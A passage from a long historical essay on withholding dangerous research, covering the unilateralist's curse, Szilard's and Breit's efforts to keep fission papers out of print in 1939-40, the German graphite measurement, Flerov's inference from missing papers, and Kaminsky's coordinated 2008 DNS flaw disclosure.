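The formula takes the rate of disclosure as given. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explained why disclosure may be too likely even when everyone means well. In their model, each group wants to publish only if publication would do more good than harm. Each group estimates the value of publishing with a random error, as likely to be too high as too low. When publication would be harmful, a group publishes by mistake if it overestimates the value enough to make it look positive.

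If each of *n* groups independently has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to publish, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 10 per cent, this is 41 per cent for five groups and 88 per cent for twenty. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic group. Bostrom and colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

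Every group in this model is unselfish, and none is biased towards publishing. The average of all the estimates would usually be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines whether the result is published, and it tends to rise as more groups join. This problem doesn't arise with beneficial results, because a few overcautious groups do little harm as long as another group publishes.

The hydrogen bomb is one of the paper's examples. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it. They thought that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear policy, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Anyone counting the capable groups beforehand would probably have left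 out magazines.

A delay also depends on people not changing their minds after they decide to keep quiet. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that fission released more neutrons than it used up, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Rotblat's case also suggests how uncertain *n* can be. Weart counted only the Paris and Columbia groups as running such experiments early in 1939, but rivals and historians can easily miss a physicist who finds the neutrons and says nothing.

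### Remedies, and which of them Szilard tried

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They described several ways of doing this, most of which Szilard had tried in some form by the spring of 1940.

The simplest way for several groups to coordinate on whether to publish is to pool their judgements by sharing data and reasoning. This is awkward when the data themselves are dangerous, and Szilard's solution was to pass manuscripts only among cooperating laboratories. But people with the same information may still disagree, as Fermi and Szilard did about how to treat a 10 per cent chance of a chain reaction.

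A group can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone, as careful buyers do when they bid less than they think an item is worth. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, projects are as likely to be good as bad, and the errors in the estimates are typically as large as the differences between projects. If only one group can act, it should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. If two groups can act, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four groups, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

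*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, extends this reasoning. A group's decision to publish makes a difference only if every other group stays silent. If the others are following their own judgement, their silence means that they all thought publication harmful, so the one group that favours publishing should suspect that it is mistaken and stay silent too. But if every group reasons this way, silence reveals nothing about what any of them thinks, and the group that favours publishing has only its own judgement to rely on.

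The essay proposes that groups that favour publication should publish only some of the time, at random. Suppose there are fifteen groups, each with a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly, and that mistaken publication is as bad as mistaken silence. A group that favours publication should then publish about 15 per cent of the time. By the essay's formulas, this cuts the chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper from 99 per cent to about 43 per cent. Joliot could not have used this method, because a laboratory that said nothing about neutrons in March 1939 had most likely not looked for them.

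In theory, voting works much better. In the example with five groups and a 10 per cent chance of error each, a majority vote is wrong only if at least three groups err at once, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time. In Washington, Fermi agreed to Szilard's wish for a vote and to abide by the majority among three people.

A vote cannot correct an error that all the voters make. In 1939 Fermi, Bohr and the French all doubted that anyone would build a bomb soon. The result would also have depended on who voted. The leaders of the Paris and Columbia groups preferred to publish, so a vote between the groups Weart counted would have gone against Szilard. But he would probably have won a vote among all the physicists his friends had approached by early April. Bostrom and colleagues left open whether a vote should include people who could not act themselves, and whether it should exclude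 those who would ignore the result.

Their model applies when one optimist overrules a cautious majority, whereas Szilard was more worried than his colleagues. Rabi's advice to yield was in effect a recommendation to conform.

Groups can also defer to a person or an institution. Bostrom and colleagues showed that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though nobody would accept such a rule. A more realistic example is the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. American microbiologists agreed to it in 1974, and it held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. Szilard and Fermi deferred to Pegram, who chose publication. Szilard also took the question to the government's uranium committee, but in April 1940 the only response he got was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor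 themselves.

None of this helps a scientist who loses credit by keeping quiet. Szilard addressed that problem by lodging papers with journals and, later, proposing the fund for young physicists. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit, who organised the American committee on fission papers, told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

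### Incentives, distrust and Szilard's bargaining argument

Joliot's refusal only partly fits the unilateralist's curse, a model in which everyone acts for the common good and disagrees only about the harm. The French did underestimate the danger, but they also doubted that every laboratory would join, and they stood to lose credit and funding.

The waiting-time formula helps explain why the doubt mattered so much. If ten groups each average one disclosure a year, one group's silence lengthens the average wait by only about four days. If there are two groups, it lengthens the wait by six months. The French, like Fermi, believed that they had many competitors. A group that thinks it has nine competitors has little reason to withhold a discovery, even if it has only one and its silence would cause a much longer delay.

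In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled thinking that Joliot and Fermi were the two men most likely to see the possibility of a chain reaction. In his letter of 2 February, however, he told Joliot that physicists in America were discussing the subject fairly widely, which made secrecy look less promising. Szilard might have done better to tell Joliot how few competitors he had.

After the first French note appeared in March, Szilard returned to his argument that Columbia could gain bargaining power by withholding its results even if no one else did. He reasoned that Joliot would have to agree to withhold his own, because Columbia could read Joliot's results while he could not read Columbia's. Fermi thought there was no secret left to protect, and others at Columbia called the attempt futile and a breach of scientific custom.

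Joliot could make the next measurement himself, so the pressure would at best have worked slowly. Meanwhile, German physicists could have read every French paper, and the Columbia physicists would have lost credit for their work.

Early in 1940, Szilard gained the advantage he had described, learning from Joliot's published figures while keeping his own reactor paper out of print. The French began withholding fission papers after war broke out, according to Weart, but Szilard's advantage was not the reason.

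Szilard had more success with the opposite threat, to publish. When he sent the reactor paper to the *Physical Review* in February 1940, he planned to tell the government that he would publish it unless officials asked him not to and took some action on uranium. Einstein passed on the warning in March, and the uranium committee met again in April. The threat gave officials a reason to act because publication might help Germany, whereas Joliot had much less to fear if Columbia withheld its results.

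### What deference can suppress

Deferring to others can also keep useful research out of print. A rule requiring every group's consent would reverse the curse, because one mistaken group could block a paper that would do more good than harm. If each of five groups had an independent 10 per cent chance of making that mistake, at least one would block the paper 41 per cent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues accepted that history may count against their principle, since dissenters began much of what people now regard as progress. Their example was Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it was wrong to do so. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas found it embarrassing that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church. They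 also worried that deference could help already powerful groups act together, like mafia bosses in a cartel. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession about history to argue against them.

Their best reply is that scholars used to be too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have brought them closer to the right amount of independence. Scientists now win honours for being original and first, which makes excessive deference less likely, and this was already true of Joliot's group. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the principle depend on how conformist a field already is, which is hard to measure.

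Bostrom and colleagues summed up one version of deference as "comply in action, defy in thought". AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, did this when it held back a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-2. According to Shevlane, the company thought people were overemphasising the risk of fake news, but withheld the model out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. If OpenAI had overestimated the danger, AI21 would have repeated its mistake despite having judged the risk correctly. If OpenAI was right, AI21's restraint could help only until a less deferential group released a comparable model.

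Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argued that existing institutions often deal with the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch the dangers. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He pointed to experiments that altered flu viruses, where the researchers answered critics with internal reviews and reviews by other researchers with similar priorities. Fission research in 1939 had even less oversight, and once a paper appeared in *Nature*, nobody could stop German physicists from using it.

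## What withholding fission papers from 1940 did in Germany and the Soviet Union

American physicists began vetting fission papers before publication in 1940, a year after Szilard's agreement had failed. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) reports that the German government had already stopped open publication on fission in the autumn of 1939, and Weart found that French and British scientists withheld their fission papers once war broke out. Physicists in the United States and the Soviet Union had kept publishing almost as freely as before, so an American journal was one of the few places where a German physicist could still learn something new about uranium.

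### Persuading authors one at a time

Szilard started with his own reactor paper of February 1940, in which he concluded from elaborate calculations that there was a strong possibility of making a reactor work. He asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing it until further notice. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, which was already in proof. Szilard had wanted to compensate young physicists like Anderson for delaying publication.

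The next result, a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, mattered more. The government's uranium committee had recommended buying four tons of graphite for it in November 1939. Anderson and Fermi made the measurement at Columbia in April 1940 and found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor of natural uranium and graphite looked feasible. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had chosen publication a year earlier, reconsidered and asked Fermi to say nothing, and Fermi agreed. The result still circulated inside the government, and Smyth recorded that by 15 May Alexander Sachs, who had taken Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, was using it to argue for more support.

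Late in May Louis Turner sent Szilard his paper on the element later named plutonium. Szilard answered at once that his own reactor paper was secret. His reply implied that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, which was at best an exaggeration. Turner then asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing his paper.

Szilard could not persuade authors whose work he did not know about. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons turns into element 93, now called neptunium. They also deduced that neptunium decays into a very long-lived element 94, now called plutonium. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which according to Weart helped to settle the argument over secrecy in the United States. McMillan and Abelson had not seen how their work related to fission, so asking authors to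 use their own judgement was clearly not enough.

### How a paper passed through Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had talked at length with Szilard and Wigner about secrecy. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, which gave him a place in its National Research Council. At a council meeting, he proposed a committee to control publication. Smyth dated the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to around the beginning of June. Some members were sceptical, but the council set up a "Reference Committee" for all fields of possible military interest and put Breit in charge of a subcommittee on uranium. He immediately began writing to journal editors on his own initiative.

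Authors still sent their papers to journals as usual. If an editor doubted whether a paper was safe to print, he sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through L. P. Eisenhart, the chairman of the main committee. Breit usually circulated it by post to the other members of the subcommittee: Jesse Beams, Lyman Briggs, Pegram, Harold Urey and Wigner. They commented on whether the journal should publish it, and Breit told the editor the outcome. The journal could print papers that the members thought harmless. Under Breit's plan, sensitive papers would go only to a limited number of people working on the subject.

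Most of these reviewers knew what the government wanted to protect. Briggs chaired the uranium committee, and Pegram and Wigner had attended its meetings. Editors without that knowledge only had to notice that a paper might be sensitive, but they could still miss one, as McMillan and Abelson's letter had shown. The system did withhold later work on plutonium. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) notes that a paper dated 28 January 1941, by Glenn Seaborg and colleagues, on making the first sample was not published until 1946.

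The biggest change since 1939 was the war. Breit wrote his letters while German troops were pursuing a defeated French army. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told him he would have opposed withholding papers six months earlier but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis". The Paris group, which had refused to withhold papers in 1939, was already doing so.

Control had also moved from laboratories to journals, so Breit needed the cooperation of only a few editors, whereas Szilard had needed a promise from every laboratory that might find something. Breit also wrote as a member of a national committee, which gave him an authority that two refugees at Columbia had lacked. Recorded dates and a promise of later publication protected researchers' credit. That probably helped, but it is unlikely to have been decisive, because Szilard had offered recorded dates in 1939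 without success.

The arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945. By then Breit's subcommittee had almost nothing to read, because most American physicists had moved to war work and stopped writing ordinary papers.

### Bothe's graphite

Weart wrote that if Fermi had published the carbon measurement, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed". German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, gave it up as a moderator, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments in several countries, also attributes "profound consequences" to the German measurement.

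Physicists express how readily a nucleus absorbs a neutron as a target area, called a cross section. For weak absorbers such as carbon, they measure it in millibarns (10⁻²⁷ square centimetres). In December 1939 Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, estimated carbon's cross section at 3 millibarns. In April 1940 Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a uranium and carbon reactor would stop multiplying neutrons if the figure reached 7.8. Earlier published measurements gave only an upper limit of 10, so they did not settle whether such a reactor could work. Fermi withheld a figure of 3.0, the same as Heisenberg's estimate.

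Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reconstructed what happened next from the German project's secret reports. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested graphite from Siemens, probably the purest carbon made in large quantities in Germany. They built a graphite sphere 110 centimetres across, put a neutron source in the middle and lowered the sphere into a tank of water. Some neutrons escaped into the water, slowed down and drifted back into the graphite. Bothe and Jensen then repeated the measurement with a layer of cadmium around the sphere to keep these slow neutrons out. The difference between the two measurements showed how the returning neutrons had spread.

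If graphite absorbed nothing, the returning neutrons would have spread evenly. Instead they were 1.36 times as dense near the edge as near the centre. From this Bothe and Jensen calculated a diffusion length of 36 centimetres, which is a measure of how far slow neutrons drift before the material absorbs them. Heisenberg's estimate implied 61 centimetres. The absorption cross section follows from

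σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

where *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume, σₛ is the cross section for bouncing off a nucleus and *L* is the diffusion length. Because *L* is squared, a length of 36 centimetres instead of 61 means almost three times as much absorption. The graphite came out at about 9 millibarns, well over Höcker's limit.

Bothe and Jensen knew that impurities might be causing the extra absorption, so they burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the 3.3 grams of ash. If impurities in the ash accounted for all the extra absorption, a pressed disc of it should have absorbed about 25 per cent of the neutrons, but it absorbed 7 per cent. They attributed the rest to the carbon itself and put its cross section at 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1. They concluded that even the best industrial carbon could hardly serve as a moderator without enriched uranium.

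The missing impurity was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that graphite for a reactor could contain no more than about one boron atom per million carbon atoms. The Siemens graphite had about seven. When the graphite burned, much of the boron escaped as vapour instead of staying in the ash. Bothe had argued that anything that survived Siemens's graphite furnace, at well over 2,000°C, would also survive burning at a much lower temperature. His argument was reasonable, and chemists did not fully understand how the boron escapes until the 1950s.

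After the war Heisenberg offered a simpler explanation, that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the experiment. Park and colleagues tested this with a modern simulation and found that just 1 per cent of air would have more than doubled the absorption, whereas Bothe's data closely match what graphite with that boron content should give.

In the first days of January 1941 Fermi ran the same ash test on American graphite and was also puzzled, because he found less than half the absorption he expected. Szilard suggested that boron was boiling off. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the manufacturer National Carbon, replied that any loss would be small, giving much the same reason as Bothe. But Fermi already had a low absorption figure for carbon and a separate measurement of the boron in his sample, so he was unlikely to attribute the difference to the carbon. Bothe had neither, which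 is the best argument that the withheld figure mattered.

### What the missing figure cost the German project

If Fermi had published his figure for carbon in the summer of 1940, Bothe would have had to explain why his own carbon absorbed more than twice as many neutrons as American carbon. Impurities would have been the obvious explanation. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found evidence of them without Fermi's figure, by examining the light that the Siemens graphite gave off in an electric arc. The light showed signs of boron, and in April 1941 Hanle reported that boron might account for Bothe's result. He also suggested that some of the boron had escaped during burning. On this evidence, withholding Fermi's figure delayed the correction by about three months, from Bothe's report in January to Hanle's in April.

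German secrecy may have done more damage. The Army Ordnance Office, which ran the project, sent reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's results directly.

The correction changed little when it did reach the Army. In February 1942 the Army's reviewers acknowledged that the graphite had contained some boron and that pure carbon probably absorbed less than Bothe had found. They still rejected graphite because it was "practically impossible" to make it any purer. Their decision therefore depended on the supply of pure graphite as well as on the mistaken cross section, and publishing an American paper could not have improved that supply.

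Manufacturers make graphite from coke, and the purest coke comes from petroleum. Siemens imported American petroleum coke until January 1940 and later used various cokes made from coal. Park and colleagues calculated that the Siemens graphite had a neutron absorption cross-section of about 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 for the best American grade in 1942. High temperatures could drive out many other impurities but not boron, which remained when Georg Joos and Hanle passed strong electric currents through graphite in March 1940. Germany was also so short of coke that Hitler feared for steel production.

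American graphite was only just good enough for a reactor. Szilard and Fermi considered beryllium and heavy water as alternatives until early 1942, when physicists visiting a small Pennsylvania manufacturer learned that it used an exceptionally pure local coke. National Carbon then made graphite from the same coke, with hotter furnaces, under the highest wartime priority. The first reactor, which Fermi started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, contained more than 350 tonnes of graphite. A measurement had shown the Americans two and a half years earlier that carbon would probably work, but that alone was not enough to build a reactor.

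Popp and de Klerk argued that the scientific case for choosing heavy water over graphite was not compelling. They cited 1947 letters in which Siemens told Heisenberg that purer graphite would have been no problem, and a 1980 calculation that a larger reactor could have worked even with Bothe's graphite. But according to Park and colleagues, the Siemens manager was talking about a small quantity, and the larger reactor would have been impractically big. Popp has since changed his view, and in 2026 he, de Klerk and Reed called heavy water the correct choice and Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct". Bothe was right that the graphite he had was unsuitable, but "absolutely correct" overstates the accuracy of his measurement. His result was about a fifth too high for that graphite, because he used a poor value for the scattering cross section, and more than double the correct value for pure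 carbon.

Sugar was a more promising source. In 1940 Joos found that carbon made from sugar contained almost no boron and proposed producing a few kilograms for tests. Bothe supported the proposal in June of that year. Publishing Fermi's result would have strengthened the case for trying this on a larger scale. But making hundreds of tonnes of dense graphite from sugar would have been an enormous job for a project with fewer than a hundred staff.

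It is also unclear when the Germans chose heavy water. Popp and colleagues dated the Army's decision to May 1940, but also wrote that it rested on Bothe's measurement, which came eight months later. Popp and de Klerk had found no document recording the decision. If the Army had decided by May 1940, Fermi's figure would have come too late to influence it. But Bothe was still recommending carbon in June and testing it the following January, so the question was probably open in practice.

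Heavy water also had advantages of its own. Höcker calculated that it would multiply neutrons about ten times as well as carbon, and Germany had just occupied the Norwegian plant that made it. The plant produced about 10 kilograms a month at first and eventually 180. Heisenberg's last experiment, in the spring of 1945, used about 1,400 kilograms and did not sustain a chain reaction. The first American heavy-water reactor had needed about 6,300 kilograms.

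Popp and de Klerk described a missed opportunity unrelated to American secrecy. In the spring of 1940 the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of frozen carbon dioxide, which can also act as a moderator. He asked for all the uranium available and received 185 kilograms, and the experiment failed. A later calculation suggests that 12 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide would have sustained a chain reaction.

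The project also had little money and low priority. It cost about 10 million marks over the whole war, while the V-2 rocket cost 2 billion. In December 1941, with the German advance stalled near Moscow, the Army decided to support only research that would soon be useful, and shortly afterward it handed the uranium work to a civilian council.

Fermi's figure might even have misled German readers. Park and colleagues think errors in his method made his result of 3.0 too low, since the commercial graphite he used should have absorbed more. American physicists who repeated the measurement in 1942 got 4.9. A German group that trusted Fermi's figure might have ordered tons of Siemens graphite and built a reactor that could not work.

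Weart's claim is therefore possible but unlikely. If the papers had been published, German scientists would probably have seriously considered graphite for longer and might have looked for pure carbon earlier. To build a reactor, they would still have needed a new source of graphite, far more uranium and a government willing to pay for both.

### The plutonium route

German physicists could reach Turner's conclusion without an experiment. In the summer of 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a theorist who worked closely with Heisenberg, reasoned that uranium-238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and turn into element 93. He expected this element to split like uranium-235 and to be much easier to extract. Withholding Turner's paper therefore gained a few months at most.

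Von Weizsäcker had picked the wrong element, 93, which decays too quickly to be used in a bomb. According to Popp and de Klerk, the journal containing McMillan and Abelson's letter reached Berlin in July or August, and German physicists learned from the letter that the element to extract was 94. If Breit's committee had started a few weeks earlier and stopped the letter, von Weizsäcker might have kept thinking about 93 for some time. Germany had no working cyclotron, the particle accelerator that physicists needed to make measurable samples of element 94.

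There is good evidence that the Germans understood the importance of what they had read. Von Weizsäcker called easy chemical separation the main benefit of the invention in patent claims quoted in Schäfer's *Plutoniumbombe und zivile Atomkraft* (2013). Physics World dated his draft application to 1941. That August, Fritz Houtermans, a physicist outside the official project, described a reactor for producing plutonium.

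Yet Germany did not start a plutonium programme. Popp and colleagues found that the Army's review of February 1942, which drew on about 140 secret reports, praised element 94 as a possible explosive in its introduction but cited no studies of it in the technical chapters. Bothe's cyclotron in Heidelberg did not start up until 1944, and nobody on the project used the captured cyclotrons in Paris and Copenhagen.

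Historians disagree about why the Germans did little with the plutonium route. Popp and de Klerk argued that the scientists avoided progress so that politicians would not demand a bomb. Schäfer thought this too flattering. Two members of the project, Erich Bagge and Kurt Diebner, complained in 1957 that leading colleagues had neglected the separation of uranium-235 because they expected to get plutonium from a reactor. The patent claims fit Schäfer's reading better, since a physicist who wanted to keep officials away from a bomb would hardly have drafted claims on a way to make one. But on either account the Germans knew about the plutonium route for most of the war, so withholding Turner's paper can have made little difference to the outcome.

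A secret memorandum may have mattered more. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote to the British government explaining how fast neutrons could make a bomb from nearly pure uranium-235. Popp and colleagues considered the lack of a German equivalent the greatest obstacle to a German bomb programme, because officials had nothing to base a decision on. But Frisch and Peierls apparently took only a few days over their memorandum, and German physicists were capable of similar work, so secrecy could protect the idea only until someone in Germany worked it out.

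### What the Allies went without

British and French researchers also lacked the carbon figure. The Paris group had already committed to heavy water. When France fell, members of the group escaped to England, and Weart found that the British then followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely moderator. He thought that Anderson and Fermi's measurement could have changed the direction of their work.

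Szilard's 1939 plan to circulate manuscripts would have avoided this problem. In 1940 the American physicists first restricted publication in their own journals, and cooperation with the British developed slowly. Smyth wrote that some exchange of information began that year, but Urey and Pegram's trip in the autumn of 1941 was the first any Americans made to England specifically to discuss uranium.

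Withholding the papers probably did little harm to the British bomb effort. In December 1940 John Cockcroft suggested in a letter that plutonium was worth investigating, and the letter reached Lawrence at Berkeley. But the British had few people to spare and chose to concentrate on uranium-235, which requires no reactor. A better moderator would have mattered more to a country trying to generate power or produce plutonium.

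### What Flerov noticed

Soviet physicists also lacked the carbon figure, and according to Weart they did not at first seriously consider carbon as a moderator. But in April 1942 Georgy Flerov, who had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, wrote to Stalin that he had looked through recent American, British and German physics journals and found no mention of fission. He inferred from this that scientists in those countries were working on something, and urged Stalin to act on "the uranium problem". *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) describes the letter, which a Moscow newspaper first printed in full in 1988.

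Flerov was right, and he worked it out without secret documents. He could have inferred nothing from a single missing paper. But papers on fission had filled the journals in 1939 and had now disappeared from them in three countries at once, although physicists had strong scientific reasons to keep studying it. This is an almost pure example of the attention effect, because Flerov learned that other people thought fission was worth hiding but learned nothing about graphite or plutonium.

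Breit's committee was only partly responsible for the lack of fission papers. Fewer would have appeared anyway once American physicists had moved to radar and other war work, and a reader might still have wondered why so many well-known nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. The British and German silence had begun before Breit wrote to any editor.

The letter's effect is harder to establish. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) credits Flerov with prompting Stalin to set up a bomb programme "promptly". Pais's account, which relies on an interview with Igor Golovin, suggests a slower and less certain connection. Golovin, who had worked on the Soviet bomb and later assisted its scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, thought the letter may have played some role but said it was still unclear what had made the government reconsider. Flerov complained to Stalin that officials had ignored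 his earlier letters on the subject.

Soviet scientists had proposed work on uranium well before Flerov noticed the missing fission papers. In the autumn of 1940 Kurchatov reported to the Academy of Sciences on the possibility of a chain reaction, but the scientists decided they knew too little to ask the government for major funding. A few months later Maslov (1941), a physicist in Kharkov, wrote in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* that uranium-235 could probably serve as an extremely powerful explosive, and asked for a special laboratory. He and two colleagues had already designed a centrifuge to separate the isotope. Leading scientists in Moscow strongly criticised the idea of a military programme, and Maslov's appeal failed.

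Maslov's letter also complicates the case for secrecy. He based his argument on recent research, most of it published abroad, so open Western papers had given Soviet physicists enough to propose a bomb by early 1941, and withholding later papers could not undo that. The early proposals lacked evidence that any other country took the idea seriously enough to spend money on it.

Flerov's inference supplied some evidence of this kind, but spies could supply better evidence. In November 1942 Stalin summoned four senior scientists and asked how seriously to take his information that an atomic bomb might be built within a few years. They told him that the work was important, and he chose Kurchatov to lead it. Stalin's question sounds like a response to intelligence reports. He could learn from Flerov's letter that foreign physicists had stopped publishing on fission, but not how soon they might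 have a bomb. The letter is also unlikely to have prompted the meeting by itself, since the meeting took place seven months later. Most plausibly, the letter gave Stalin's advisers a reason to believe what the spies reported.

It is also unclear whether the 1942 decision produced a bomb much sooner. Golovin said that the real work began only after the war in Europe ended. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, and the first test followed in August 1949. The German invasion of June 1941 had diverted scientists to more urgent projects, which probably delayed the Soviet programme far more than any missing American paper did.

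Allied physicists were reading German journals in the same way and were mostly reassured. Popp and colleagues counted some 500 wartime papers in German journals on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by people whom a bomb programme would have needed full time. In Britain, Peierls surveyed the German literature for the first few years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. Soviet scientists drew a similar conclusion from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg edited.

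The American journals might have alarmed Flerov less if they had kept printing harmless papers on fission, although few physicists were left to write them. Readers might not have trusted such papers anyway. In a review for the British, probably written in late 1941, Klaus Fuchs, who later confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, thought a German article on separating isotopes had little practical value, but warned that it could be a "blind". In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, had the same worry about a German paper on uranium. It suggested that the Germans were far behind, and he could not rule out that they had published it to give that impression.

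## Announcing a danger while withholding the method

American physicists in 1940 kept quiet about fission altogether, so Flerov's only clue was the absence of their papers. Silence does not work when the people in danger have to protect themselves, because they need to know about the danger. A warner can then announce that it exists but withhold how it works. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar when they announced GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, but each withheld a finished model rather than a method.

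The announcement also helps attackers, who learn from it where to look and that the search will succeed. Withholding the method is useful only if defenders can act on the warning before attackers rediscover the method or somebody leaks it. It works best when defenders do not need to know the method, since anything that thousands of defenders know will soon reach attackers.

### Kaminsky and the internet's naming system

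Early in 2008 the American security consultant Dan Kaminsky found a way to insert false addresses into the Domain Name System, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. As Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, we have a problem* explains, a server that does not have an address sends another server a request containing a random number, and accepts only a reply with the same number. A forger therefore had about one chance in 65,000 of guessing the number, and few opportunities to try. Kaminsky's method let a forger keep guessing until a guess was right, usually within seconds. The server would then send everyone who asked for a particular bank's site to a fake copy.

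Kaminsky took the problem to Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most popular naming software. Vixie told him to discuss it only in person, by landline or by encrypted email. On 31 March sixteen engineers met at a Microsoft office near Seattle, many of them without knowing why they had come. CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, then contacted about 150 vendors. According to *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), CERT gave no details in its first message and only asked which vendors had written their own naming software. It explained the flaw and the timetable in a second message.

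The engineers chose a fix that users could install without understanding the attack. Patched servers also varied the port, or numbered channel, from which they sent each question, so a forger had to guess two numbers at once and had about a one in a billion chance of being right. The companies agreed to release their patches together on 8 July, because a vendor that moved early would expose everyone else's customers. Kaminsky was due to explain the flaw on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, which gave administrators about a month to install the patch.

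The flaw apparently stayed secret for more than three months, although far more organisations knew about it than Szilard had tried to recruit in 1939. Vendors had more reason to keep quiet than Joliot, who could gain credit and funding by publishing first, because talking would have put their own customers at risk. Kaminsky had also set a date for full disclosure, so he was asking for only temporary silence.

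Secrecy became harder once the patches were out. Vendors urged customers to install them but would not say exactly why. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public, and some of them called him a grandstander. On 9 July he briefed a few prominent hackers in confidence, including Thomas Ptacek of the firm Matasano Security, who then vouched for him publicly. Bejtlich (2008) still objected in *Re: Speculation*, a post to a security mailing list, that requests not to speculate "invite the very attention they seek to avoid". Bejtlich also had to advise managers on costs and benefits, and could not simply tell them to trust Kaminsky.

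On 21 July the German researcher Halvar Flake posted a more precise objection, *DNS Speculation* (Flake, 2008), to the same list. Flake supposed that an average person with some security background would need *N* days to work out the flaw, and a clever criminal with money at stake a quarter as long. If *N* was four, criminals would have the attack after one day while everyone else believed they had a month. Flake argued that public guessing would at least show roughly how hard the problem was. Flake had been reading a beginner's text for a few minutes every other evening, and then offered a guess and predicted that it was wrong.

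The guess was close enough, and according to eWeek, Matasano, which already knew the details, confirmed it on its blog. The post appeared thirteen days after the patches were released. Ptacek said that it was meant to appear only after Kaminsky's talk. The company took it down, but copies had already spread. Working attack code appeared two days after the post, and Faber dated the first confirmed attacks to 30 July. In an early attack, hackers redirected Google searches at a Texas internet provider to a mock page, apparently to earn money from advertisements.

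Faber estimated from traffic records how many machines were still vulnerable. Among home users, the share fell from 70 per cent to 47 per cent over the first weekend and barely moved in the second week. Among organisations' servers, it started at 62 per cent, fell by about 10 points in the first week and 8 points a week after that, and levelled off at 25 per cent after a month. So a little under half of the machines in each group were probably still exposed when the details leaked. VentureBeat reported that more than half of the visitors to Kaminsky's test page that week had not patched, down from 86 per cent just after the announcement, though people who run such a test are not a random sample. Santa Clara Magazine reported that two-thirds of vulnerable servers were fixed within a month, most of them before the leak. Faber's server figures roughly match that total but suggest that much of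 the patching came after the leak.

If the secret had lasted until August as planned, perhaps another fifth of the servers would have been safe before attack code appeared. Kaminsky was still pleased, saying "I'll take 13 over zero any day of the week."

Later that year Kaminsky (2008) acknowledged in *Black Ops 2008* that the first outsider to find the flaw had taken about two days, so Flake was right that it was too easy to find for secrecy to protect anyone for a month. But most of the security community stayed quiet while people patched, and the first confirmed attacks came only after the leak. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, since they would have left almost no trace. Even so, the request for silence probably accounted for most of the thirteen days before the leak. It failed as the unilateralist's curse predicts, when one researcher disagreed with it.

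### Two papers on bird flu

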